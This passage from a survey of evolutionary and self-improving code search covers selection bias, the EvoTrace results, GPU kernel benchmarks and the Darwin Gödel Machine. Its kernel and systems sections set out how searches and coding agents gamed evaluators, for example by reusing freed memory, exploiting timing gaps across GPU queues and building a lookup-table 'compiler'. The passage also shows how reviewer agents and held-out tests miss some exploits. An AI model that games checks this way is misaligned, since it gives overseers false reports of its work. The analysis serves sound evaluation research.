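Selection can even do harm when the score depends partly on luck. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for *agent designs*, programs that call a language model several times and combine the answers. They scored each design on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, asking each question three times, and then tested the winners on the 2025 competition. Every automated search chose a design whose accuracy fell by more than 10%. Accuracy fell by only about 5% for a simple design written by hand, which asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This design also did better on the 2025 questions than any of the evolved or sampled designs.

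The new questions were probably harder, which would explain the 5%. Much of the rest could come from selection. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a design's measured accuracy to half a percentage point takes more than 60 repetitions per question. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with only three it is about 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 points. Suppose a search tries 50 equally good designs. The highest of 50 random scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear about 5 points better than it is, and the overestimate grows as the search tries more designs.

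They propose testing every design a few times, then retesting the best fifth with many more repetitions. This takes about half as much testing as evaluating every design thoroughly. With this method, independent sampling found a design that did about as well as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

Jaswal and colleagues had the same problem with a robot arm that had to follow a moving target. LIMEN's best program scored 67% with three trained agents, but 45% when they trained ten new ones for just as long.

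### What changes during a run

It is hard to tell from a final score how the search reached it. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of 121 runs, containing 10,672 programs. The dataset, EvoTrace, covers four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks (six mathematical and ten from programming contests). A companion tool, EvoReplay, can restart a search from any recorded point with something changed.

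A language model sorted the edits into nine types, such as fixing a bug, adding a component or replacing the central algorithm. The most common type was changing numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. Compared with other edits, the odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high for replacing a central algorithm, 1.61 times as high for making code more efficient, and 3.58 times as high for adding or removing an external library. If 20% of other edits raised the score, these odds would correspond to success rates of 28%, 29% and 47%.

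The library figure is the least reliable. It is based on 104 edits, and this was the only type on which the model's labels did not agree with those of a researcher who labelled a sample of 200 edits without seeing the model's. Edits that changed settings were about 1.3 times as common among the steps that set a new best score as among edits in general, so they were also worthwhile.

Searches also restored code that earlier edits in the same line of descent had deleted. In a typical run, this accounted for about 30% of the added lines. In one case, an edit changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, a descendant changed it back, and the search then repeated the cycle. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and trivial changes to comments and spacing. The share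 of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some increase is expected because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing, and restoring a line is a sensible way to correct a bad edit. However, repeatedly trying the same constant seems to have little benefit.

To test whether breakthroughs were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a new best score and sent each edit's prompt to a language model ten more times. The replies almost always ran but were essentially never the same program, and the median reply reached 76% of the original score. They conclude that a breakthrough's gain is largely reproducible, but the 76% alone doesn't show this. If the parent had scored 90 and the breakthrough 100, a reply that scored 76 would be worse than the parent.

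The retuning experiment is more informative. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out up to eight adjustable numbers in each. They then tuned only those numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. With only 24 trials per program, this improved 22 of the 36. They compared 15 of the retuned programs with the final results of their runs, and 13 matched or beat them. On one Heilbronn problem, 100 rounds of evolution had reached 0.521, while retuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886. Evolution had still produced the programs that the optimiser started from, but it seems wasteful to use a language model to adjust constants late in a run when an ordinary optimiser can do it as well or better.

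The programming contests allowed a held-out test because their organisers judge entries on private cases as well as public ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem. In nine, the private score fell while the public score rose. Six of these losses were small, some only a few rating points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On the problem where ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points, OpenEvolve gained 1,606, so neither the system nor the problem alone predicts whether a public gain will carry over to the private cases.

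### Mutation that keeps returning to the same programs

Selection keeps returning the search to the same few parents, which might explain the repeated constants. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ruled out this explanation in their experiment by removing selection. They gave a language model a short program that steers an agent around a grid and asked for a variant, then a variant of that, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. They did this with 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs.

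They also reduced each program to its *skeleton*, which keeps the arrangement of loops and conditions but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps. Ordinary genetic programming, which replaced random subtrees, produced about 143. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

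The number of skeletons depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Requests for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140, about as many as random mutation, while requests for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7. The number also varied by model, from as few as one for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per prompt.

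The greater variety from random mutation doesn't show that it is the better method, because the researchers didn't measure whether any of the programs were useful, and random changes to code usually aren't. The small programming language they used may also be less familiar to the models than Python. But the result helps explain why evolutionary systems need archives and islands, and why four copies of one model covered fewer kinds of Core War behaviour than four different models did. Drawing independent samples doesn't necessarily avoid the lack of variety, since they all come from the same model. In the study by Oved and colleagues, the best scores from independent samples also levelled off.

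### What a fair comparison needs

The methods being compared should get equal amounts of whichever resource is scarce. That is usually tokens, but when each program takes hours to test, as in much of engineering, the number of tests may be the better measure.

The methods being compared also need the same information. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes expert advice, such as placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both sampling methods worse, perhaps because it was written to address ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt is therefore not enough if the prompt was written for one of them. Gideoni and colleagues used plain prompts in their main comparisons. The starting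 program can supply just as much information as the prompt.

Each method needs several runs because results can vary widely. On the harder task, a single run of LIMEN might have given 76% or less than 10%. The winning programs then need a held-out test, and someone has to check that they actually do the job. Otherwise the method that is best at finding exploits may win the comparison.

### Who changes the problem

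The most striking result in the study by Gideoni and colleagues came from reformulating a problem, rather than from evolution or sampling. The problem, one of AlphaEvolve's, is to find a function whose last sign change comes as early as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by searching among functions built from a few polynomials, a form that mathematicians had chosen. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods then all reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

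They infer that current systems are open-ended only within limits. A language model can in principle write any program, but people decide what kind of object the program should return, and in this case that decision constrained the result more than the search did. If so, open-ended discovery would depend less on better ways of choosing parent programs than on systems that can reformulate the problem themselves.

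The obstacle is that a new formulation usually needs a new evaluator. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed more polynomials, they had to change the code that checked the answers, and they stopped adding terms when numerical errors appeared. A program search that could make the same changes might exploit such errors instead of stopping, as AlphaEvolve did with numerical integrals.

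## GPU kernels and systems code: speed as the measure of success

In many of the mathematical problems above, nobody knew the best answer, and some evaluators only approximated the quantity they should have measured. Making an existing program faster looks safer, because the existing program already gives the right answers and the score is the measured running time.

### Why running time makes an attractive score

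A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), usually as thousands of parallel threads that each handle a small part of the data. Most of a neural network's running time goes to a few kinds of operation, such as matrix multiplication. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, comes with kernels for the standard operations. Specialists can often write faster ones in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, but such specialists are rare.

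One common improvement is to fuse two operations. Suppose a network adds two tables of numbers and then replaces every negative result with zero. Two separate kernels read both tables, write the sums to memory, read them back and write the final results, for a total of five passes over memory. A fused kernel only reads both tables and writes the final results, for a total of three. If memory traffic limits the speed, fusing makes the job up to about 1.7 times as fast.

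In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that performance problems in computer systems suit automated search especially well. Running a candidate on a typical workload shows whether it is faster, and it is usually easy to check that the system still works correctly. The code that needs to change is often short enough for people to read, and simulators make testing cheap. Each of their ten case studies took at most eight hours of searching and cost at most $30.

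If speed were the only measure, a program that does nothing would score best, so checking the output matters as much as timing the program. A program can improve its score by skipping any work it doesn't need to pass that check.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published a system for writing kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested it on KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford with 250 PyTorch tasks that range from single operations to whole networks. It worked in four stages:

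1. A language model rewrote the PyTorch code as a plain function.
2. A language model translated the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, the model received a summary of the error and tried again.
3. An evolutionary search made the kernel faster. In each of ten generations, several language models proposed four new kernels. Their prompts contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, along with measurements of where the time went. Some prompts asked for a crossover of two kernels.
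4. An archive stored the successful kernels, and the system retrieved those from related tasks as examples for new ones.

The report claimed that 186 of the 250 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's own, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. The company's announcement emphasised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations.

Some large speed-ups are possible. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, so multiplying by it only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. A kernel written for this case should easily beat a general multiplication, so the report's 57-fold speed-up isn't absurd.

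But outsiders who tested the published kernels failed to confirm the claims. In a post of 22 February, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company thanked readers, including main_horse, for discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". In the rest of the statement, quoted in Gareth Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company explained that the system had exploited how the evaluator handled memory, so some kernels passed without a real check of their answers. The system could also exploit flaws in some of the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluator, and promised to revise the paper.

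According to Halfacree, the developers had thrown out some early results before publication because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, but removing that exploit had not been enough. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 401* (2025) reported both the speed-ups and the exploit four days after the launch.

### Reused memory and constant answers

The company's statement doesn't explain the memory exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes a revised version of the benchmark, lists a pattern that fits. A kernel does no computation, and the evaluator reads its output from the same region of memory that the correct answer occupied. This could happen as follows:

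```
answer   = reference(input)
expected = copy(answer)
free(answer)                  # releases the memory but doesn't erase it
output   = candidate(input)   # asks for memory, gets the same block back
accept if output equals expected
```

The candidate only has to request a memory block of the right size and return it unchanged. It passes on every input because the evaluator has just computed the right answer and left it in that block. Running the candidate before the reference would prevent this, as would overwriting the block before the candidate runs, but adding more tests of the same kind would not. The exploit resembles one from a GenProg experiment, in which a program deleted the target files, since both depend on access the candidate should never have had.

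Other exploits on the Stanford list distort the timing. A GPU can process several queues of jobs at once, so if a kernel puts its work in one queue while the evaluator times another, the timer may stop before the work is finished. Some candidates contain a real CUDA kernel but never call it, and use the standard library instead. Their output is correct and their timing is accurate, but they don't run the custom kernel that the benchmark is meant to test.

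A task can also be flawed even if the evaluator checks it perfectly. One of the largest speedups in Sakana's report, 128 times, was for a task that applies a three-dimensional convolution, normalises the results in groups and then averages them. Normalising subtracts each group's mean from its members, which makes their average 0. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −3, −1, 1 and 3 before rescaling. Unless the network adds something back afterwards, the final answer is 0 for any input, and a program can skip the convolution. That may well explain the speedup. Such a program is correct, but useless to anyone who wants faster convolutions.

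In the Sakana team's next paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with known flaws. They also found kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A few of these can distort an average. If 196 tasks had a speed-up of 1.5 times and four had a speed-up of 80, the average would be about 3.1, but the median would still be 1.5. These were new runs with newer language models, so we can't infer from them how many of the February kernels were sound.

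### How KernelBench changed

The Stanford lab revised KernelBench after comments from many groups, including Sakana, Nvidia and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had dropped 43 tasks when it used the benchmark, some because their output barely varied and others because it reduced to a constant. The lab repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced the few it could not. Some networks with a memory had carried information over from one call to the next. They now have to take that information as an input and return it as an output.

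The lab also made the small problems bigger. Replacing negative numbers with zero had taken only 0.013 milliseconds, and starting the kernel can take up most of a time that short. If starting takes 0.010 milliseconds, a kernel that does the actual work three times as fast still takes 0.011 milliseconds in total, so it looks only 1.2 times as fast. On the larger problem the operation takes 6.97 milliseconds, and the startup time hardly matters.

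Another addition is a guideline for recognising impossible results. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes 2 × 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion of them per second in the number format used, so the multiplication needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds but can happen at the same time. A kernel with a reported time below 0.14 milliseconds has therefore not done the work. This test catches absurd claims like the ones in the Sakana case, but if a legitimate kernel takes 0.3 milliseconds, one that reaches 0.2 through cheating still passes.

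Finally, testers can now draw inputs from several random distributions, including some with extreme values and some with only positive numbers. The lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after it blocks the known ones, and it strongly recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

### Schedulers, caches and compilers

Other systems code has the same weakness when the evaluator measures how well a program does its work but not whether it does all of it. Cheng and colleagues studied a task involving language models made up of many "experts", parts that each process only some of the text. A balancing program assigns experts to GPUs and can copy heavily used ones so that no GPU has too much to do. The score averaged one number for the program's own speed and one for balance, which is the mean load per GPU divided by the largest load. Starting from a public program that took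 693 milliseconds, ShinkaEvolve found one that took 1.51 milliseconds with the same balance. An unpublished program from a leading AI company had taken 19.5 milliseconds.

That result appears genuine, but the balance formula would be easy to exploit without another check. Suppose four GPUs have loads of 9, 5, 5 and 5, for a balance of 6/9, or 0.67. A program that leaves out the popular expert causing the load of 9 can spread the other 15 units as 4, 4, 4 and 3, which raises the balance to 0.94. It also runs faster because it has less to arrange. Cheng and colleagues rightly say that checking whether a balancer has assigned all its tasks is straightforward, but someone has to remember to include it. The transaction-scheduling task in the comparison by Oved and colleagues lacked such a check.

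Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar failure with memory in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores data about every piece of text it has read in a cache, which for long texts can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel and colleagues evolved programs that decide which pieces to keep. If a program must discard 88% of 4,096 pieces, for example, it can keep 491. The evaluator then measures how well the model answers questions using what is left.

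In one run, a mutation deleted a few characters from the step that makes the choice:

```
before:  keep = positions_sorted_by_score[-k:]    # only the k best
after:   keep = positions_sorted_by_score         # all of them
```

The program now returned a list of the wrong length and discarded nothing. The model could answer almost as if there had been no compression, so the program scored far too well. The evaluator did not check that candidates kept to its limit. Poudel and colleagues changed it to check the number of positions and to treat a program that breaks the limit as invalid rather than merely poor. A programmer's typing error could have had the same effect, but the programmer would probably have been suspicious of the result, whereas selection favours any program that scores well.

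Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate exploit in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the held-out tests, which combined those features. An agent asked to write a compiler for the language C ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

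The same search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the table over it because only the visible tests counted.

### How often gains fail to carry over

These stories can't show how common the problem is. Bingchen Zhao and three colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to measure this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they presented at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Zhao and colleagues later reprinted the paper in full with *SpecBench*.

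They used two kinds of task, each with a *public* score that guided the search and a *private* score that the search did not use.

| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 GPU kernels | 10 hard planning problems, such as scheduling and packing |
| Public score | Speed of the kernel on its own | Result on a limited set of cases |
| Private score | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel | Result on the full set of cases |
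| Public gain without a private gain | 73.8% | 46.8% |

Zhao and colleagues ran each of three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) three times per task in each of five set-ups, with 100 steps per run. This came to 1,935 runs on KernelBench and 450 on ALE-Bench. They counted a run as reward hacking if the final program improved the public score but not the private one, or if a kernel with a public gain failed to run in the private test. In the basic set-up, the three models' reward hacking rates on KernelBench ranged from 70.5% to 84.0%.

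On KernelBench, what the paper's abstract calls the percentage of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. In the body, this figure is the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain. That isn't quite the same thing, because tasks with a private gain but no public one lower the figure.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that searches make most of their legitimate gains early and increasingly find exploits later. That could be right, but the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share where that gain carries over would probably grow anyway, because a longer search finds more public gains. If half of all public gains carried over at every stage, the gap would still double, from 25 to 50 points, as the share of tasks with a public gain rose from 50% to 100%. To show that later gains are worse than earlier ones, one would need the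 proportion of public gains that carry over at each stage.

The figures do show that longer searches didn't correct the problem. Similarly, *SpecBench* reports that the difference between visible and held-out results persisted throughout its searches and often grew in the worst cases.

### Overfitting or exploiting?

A program that shows a public gain without a private one hasn't necessarily cheated. A kernel may be faster on its own yet make no visible difference to training. If it accounts for 10% of the training time and becomes twice as fast, training speeds up by only about 5%, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that out. A kernel may also work well for running a finished model but lack what training requires. An engineer given only the public task might well deliver such a kernel in good faith.

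On ALE-Bench, failing on the private cases is ordinary *overfitting*, in which a program fits the cases used to select it and does worse on others. Lange and colleagues also found overfitting in some of their improved kernels. Those for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes that the search hadn't used, while one for a larger block of a network kept its advantage. In an early version of the cache experiment, programs evolved while discarding 12% of the text fell about 40 points behind standard methods when they had to discard 83%. None of these programs skipped its work or interfered with the evaluator.

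They still count as evaluator exploits under the broad definition used so far, if the designer's aim included the untested cases. ADD x was an exploit of this kind. But counting them with the lookup table in a single rate hides a difference that matters to the designer. When a kernel returns old memory, its score doesn't measure its speed, and the designer has to repair the evaluator. The score of a kernel that is fast for one input size is accurate for that size, so the designer can either add more sizes or use the kernel only for that one.

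Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs from *SpecBench* by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database could join tables, group rows and filter groups, but failed when a query required all three. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Mixing the two kinds of failure can also make results look contradictory. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller differences between visible and held-out results, but *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) found that more capable models exploited the evaluator more often when packing circles. Both can be true if better models are less likely to write a database whose parts don't fit together and more likely to find a flaw in a scorer.

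The 73.8% figure is good evidence that a kernel that runs faster in isolation often fails to make training faster. The study doesn't separate cheating from other causes, so the figure is not the rate at which language models cheat.

### What the defences can stop

*Held-out inputs* exposed the lookup table because it contained no answers for them. They are also the only defence discussed here that catches overfitting. But they don't steer the search toward the genuine compiler unless they become part of the criterion. In *SpecBench*, adding harder tests to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and held-out results from 35 points to 9 for the database, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues think that extra tests help when an agent could do the task but lacked a reason to, and can do harm when the task is too hard for it.

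*Values chosen at run time*, such as random inputs generated after the program is finished, stop a program from storing the answers in advance. They don't help when every input has the same answer, or when the program returns old memory that already holds the answer to the current input. KernelBench's inputs were already random when the AI CUDA Engineer passed the benchmark's tests.

*Restricted edits* limit what a candidate can change. Poudel and colleagues let the search rewrite only two short functions, one that scores the pieces of text and one that chooses which to keep. This makes candidates easier to read and lets the evaluator define exactly what they must return. But the mutation that kept the whole cache was a permitted edit, so the restriction was useful only together with the check on the output. Coding agents need more freedom. In Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues,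 each agent works in its own copy of a repository that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. An agent can still edit code that a note marks as off limits, so the score that counts has to come from an evaluator that the agent can't write to.

*A second agent* can read each candidate and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper does this after scoring and bars flagged candidates from becoming parents, so the exploits it catches can't spread through the population. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a similar review of kernels from Sakana's archive. For each of 59 problems, a reviewer examined the fastest kernel recorded as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the reviewer rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

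How well this works depends on the reviewer. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which language models detected exploits better than held-out tests did, and another in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of them. At that rate, if a search produces five unrelated exploits, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.63<sup>5</sup>, or about 90%, and one may be enough to take over the population. Lange and colleagues also had language models check kernels before testing them. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time. They raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% in one group of tests. But Lange and colleagues had tuned the checkers to find ordinary errors in compiling, memory access and arithmetic, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would detect exploits.

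In *self-critique*, the model doing the search reviews its own recent steps for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, later prompts include a warning. The frequency study tested this review after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and also after every step that improved the public score.

| When the model reviewed its work | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
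| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, reviewing every improvement reduced the rate by 19 points. Reviewing 15% of steps helped nearly as much, but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, so some of these differences may be chance. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every improvement raised the rate by 21 points. The results may differ because a model can recognise a kernel that works for only one input size by reading it, whereas a planning program that overfits looks much like one that doesn't. The ALE-Bench figures also come from only ten problems. On both benchmarks, the public score still determined which programs survived, regardless of the model's conclusions.

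A program that writes other programs might also start to exploit evaluators less, even if no one selects for that. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the frequency study's design to a line of agents that repeatedly rewrote their own code. Kernel tasks weren't used to select these agents, yet later agents in the line hacked such tasks less often than earlier ones. The experiment can't show which rewrites were responsible.

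## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

A program that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of 2025 instead tests each rewrite on a benchmark, so its improvements are only as trustworthy as the benchmark.

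### Waiting for a proof

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes how his design works. The designer gives the machine a *utility function*, a formula for how well it is doing. The machine's proof searcher keeps looking for a formal proof that some change to the machine's code would raise its expected utility. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the machine may even rewrite its proof searcher, provided it has proved the benefit.

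Such a proof has to start from axioms that describe everything the result depends on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hopeless for a coding agent. Whether a tool for running tests helps the agent depends on the task and on how the language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will react to a new tool.

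Searching for a proof would also take too long. If each line of a proof could be any of 100 statements, there would be 10<sup>40</sup> candidate proofs of 20 lines. And by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some beneficial changes may be impossible to prove beneficial.

Even a machine that found proofs easily would prove things only about the utility function as written. Suppose the utility is the number of right answers that a program meant to compute x² gives at x = 0 and x = 1. The machine could quickly prove that ADD x has the highest possible utility, and no proof could then justify replacing it with a program that does compute x².

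Researchers had tried self-modification without proofs before. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, discusses EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and threw out unproductive rules. In the 1990s Schmidhuber developed a method that undoes any series of self-modifications that hasn't raised the long-term rate of reward. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits Gödel Agent as the first such system to use a language model. The model reads the program's current code and changes it while the program runs.

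### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, starts with a single coding agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view a whole file or overwrite it. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
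3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on a coding benchmark.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its score, however low.

Zhang and colleagues sometimes describe the parent agent as analysing its own records, but in their experiments o1 analysed them. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they could use, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do the analysis itself.

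The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few children. Let α be an agent's score, as a fraction of tasks solved, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50%, and the second falls as the agent has more children. Suppose the archive holds three agents.

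| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 2.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 71% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 26% |

B is the most likely parent, although C scores higher, because B has no children yet. Even A keeps a small chance of being chosen, since its descendants might do better. Only an agent with a perfect score has no chance, because the benchmark could not measure any improvement on it.

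Like AlphaEvolve, the system saves compute by testing in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, each child first gets 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200.

An agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, but not the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tests. It also doesn't retrain the language model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues kept the search process fixed because evolving it too could have taken far more computing than they had available.

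### What the search found

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked, and Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the code changes and also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's smaller o3-mini attempted the Polyglot exercises. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

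The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, which roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Many of the features the agents added would be familiar to a programmer, such as viewing a range of lines instead of a whole file and replacing one passage without rewriting the rest. The final SWE-bench agent also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose between them. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents.

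Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot figures here cover only the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
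| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row has no archive, so every bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next one, and the search makes almost no progress. That supports keeping old agents, but it is weaker evidence about self-improvement, which only the row above tests. In that version the starting agent wrote every change, and the search still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require agents that had become better at rewriting code.

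The remaining 11 points are the evidence for self-improvement. The comparison isn't even, since the full run cost $22,000 and this version about $10,000, but the cheaper search had slowed down early, so spending more might not have helped much. A larger share of new agents could still edit code in the full DGM (51.3%) than when the starting agent made every change (32.5%), which also supports self-improvement. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so lucky runs of that system probably don't explain its lead there, though Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each altered version.

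The drop from 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks to 30.7% on the whole benchmark suggests that selection partly favored lucky scores, as it did in the searches for agent designs. The 50.0% on SWE-bench was measured on tasks that also guided the search, so it may be too high for the same reason.

### Do the improvements carry over?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with different language models and on the benchmark that had not guided their evolution.

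| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

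The agent evolved on SWE-bench did well everywhere it was tested. On Polyglot, it scored within two points of the agent evolved on that benchmark, which suggests it had not merely adapted to quirks of SWE-bench.

The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points when Claude models replaced o3-mini, or about three of the 225 tasks each, though Zhang and colleagues present these results as a sign that the improvements are general. Most of the agent's gains with o3-mini seem to have come from making up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more of Polyglot (32.0%) than the evolved agent did with o3-mini (30.7%), so changing the model raised the score at least as much as 80 rounds of evolution did.

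Another experiment evolved agents on Python tasks alone. They did about as well in the other languages as agents evolved on all the languages, which is better evidence that some of the changes evolved on Polyglot were general.

### Do better coders have better descendants?

Zhang and colleagues openly assume that an agent that does better on a coding benchmark should also be better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. The DGM depends on this assumption when it selects parents, and if it is wrong, the search favors agents that are not necessarily better at improving themselves.

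Wang and colleagues tested this by studying each agent's *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. After a search had finished, they calculated the correlation between the score used to judge an agent during the search and the best score that any of its descendants had reached. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that neither helps to predict the other.

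They did this for the DGM, for SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which builds on the best version of itself), and for their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). The correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites SICA's own reported rise from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified.

| Search and its measure of promise | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
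|---|---|---|
| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM: the agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
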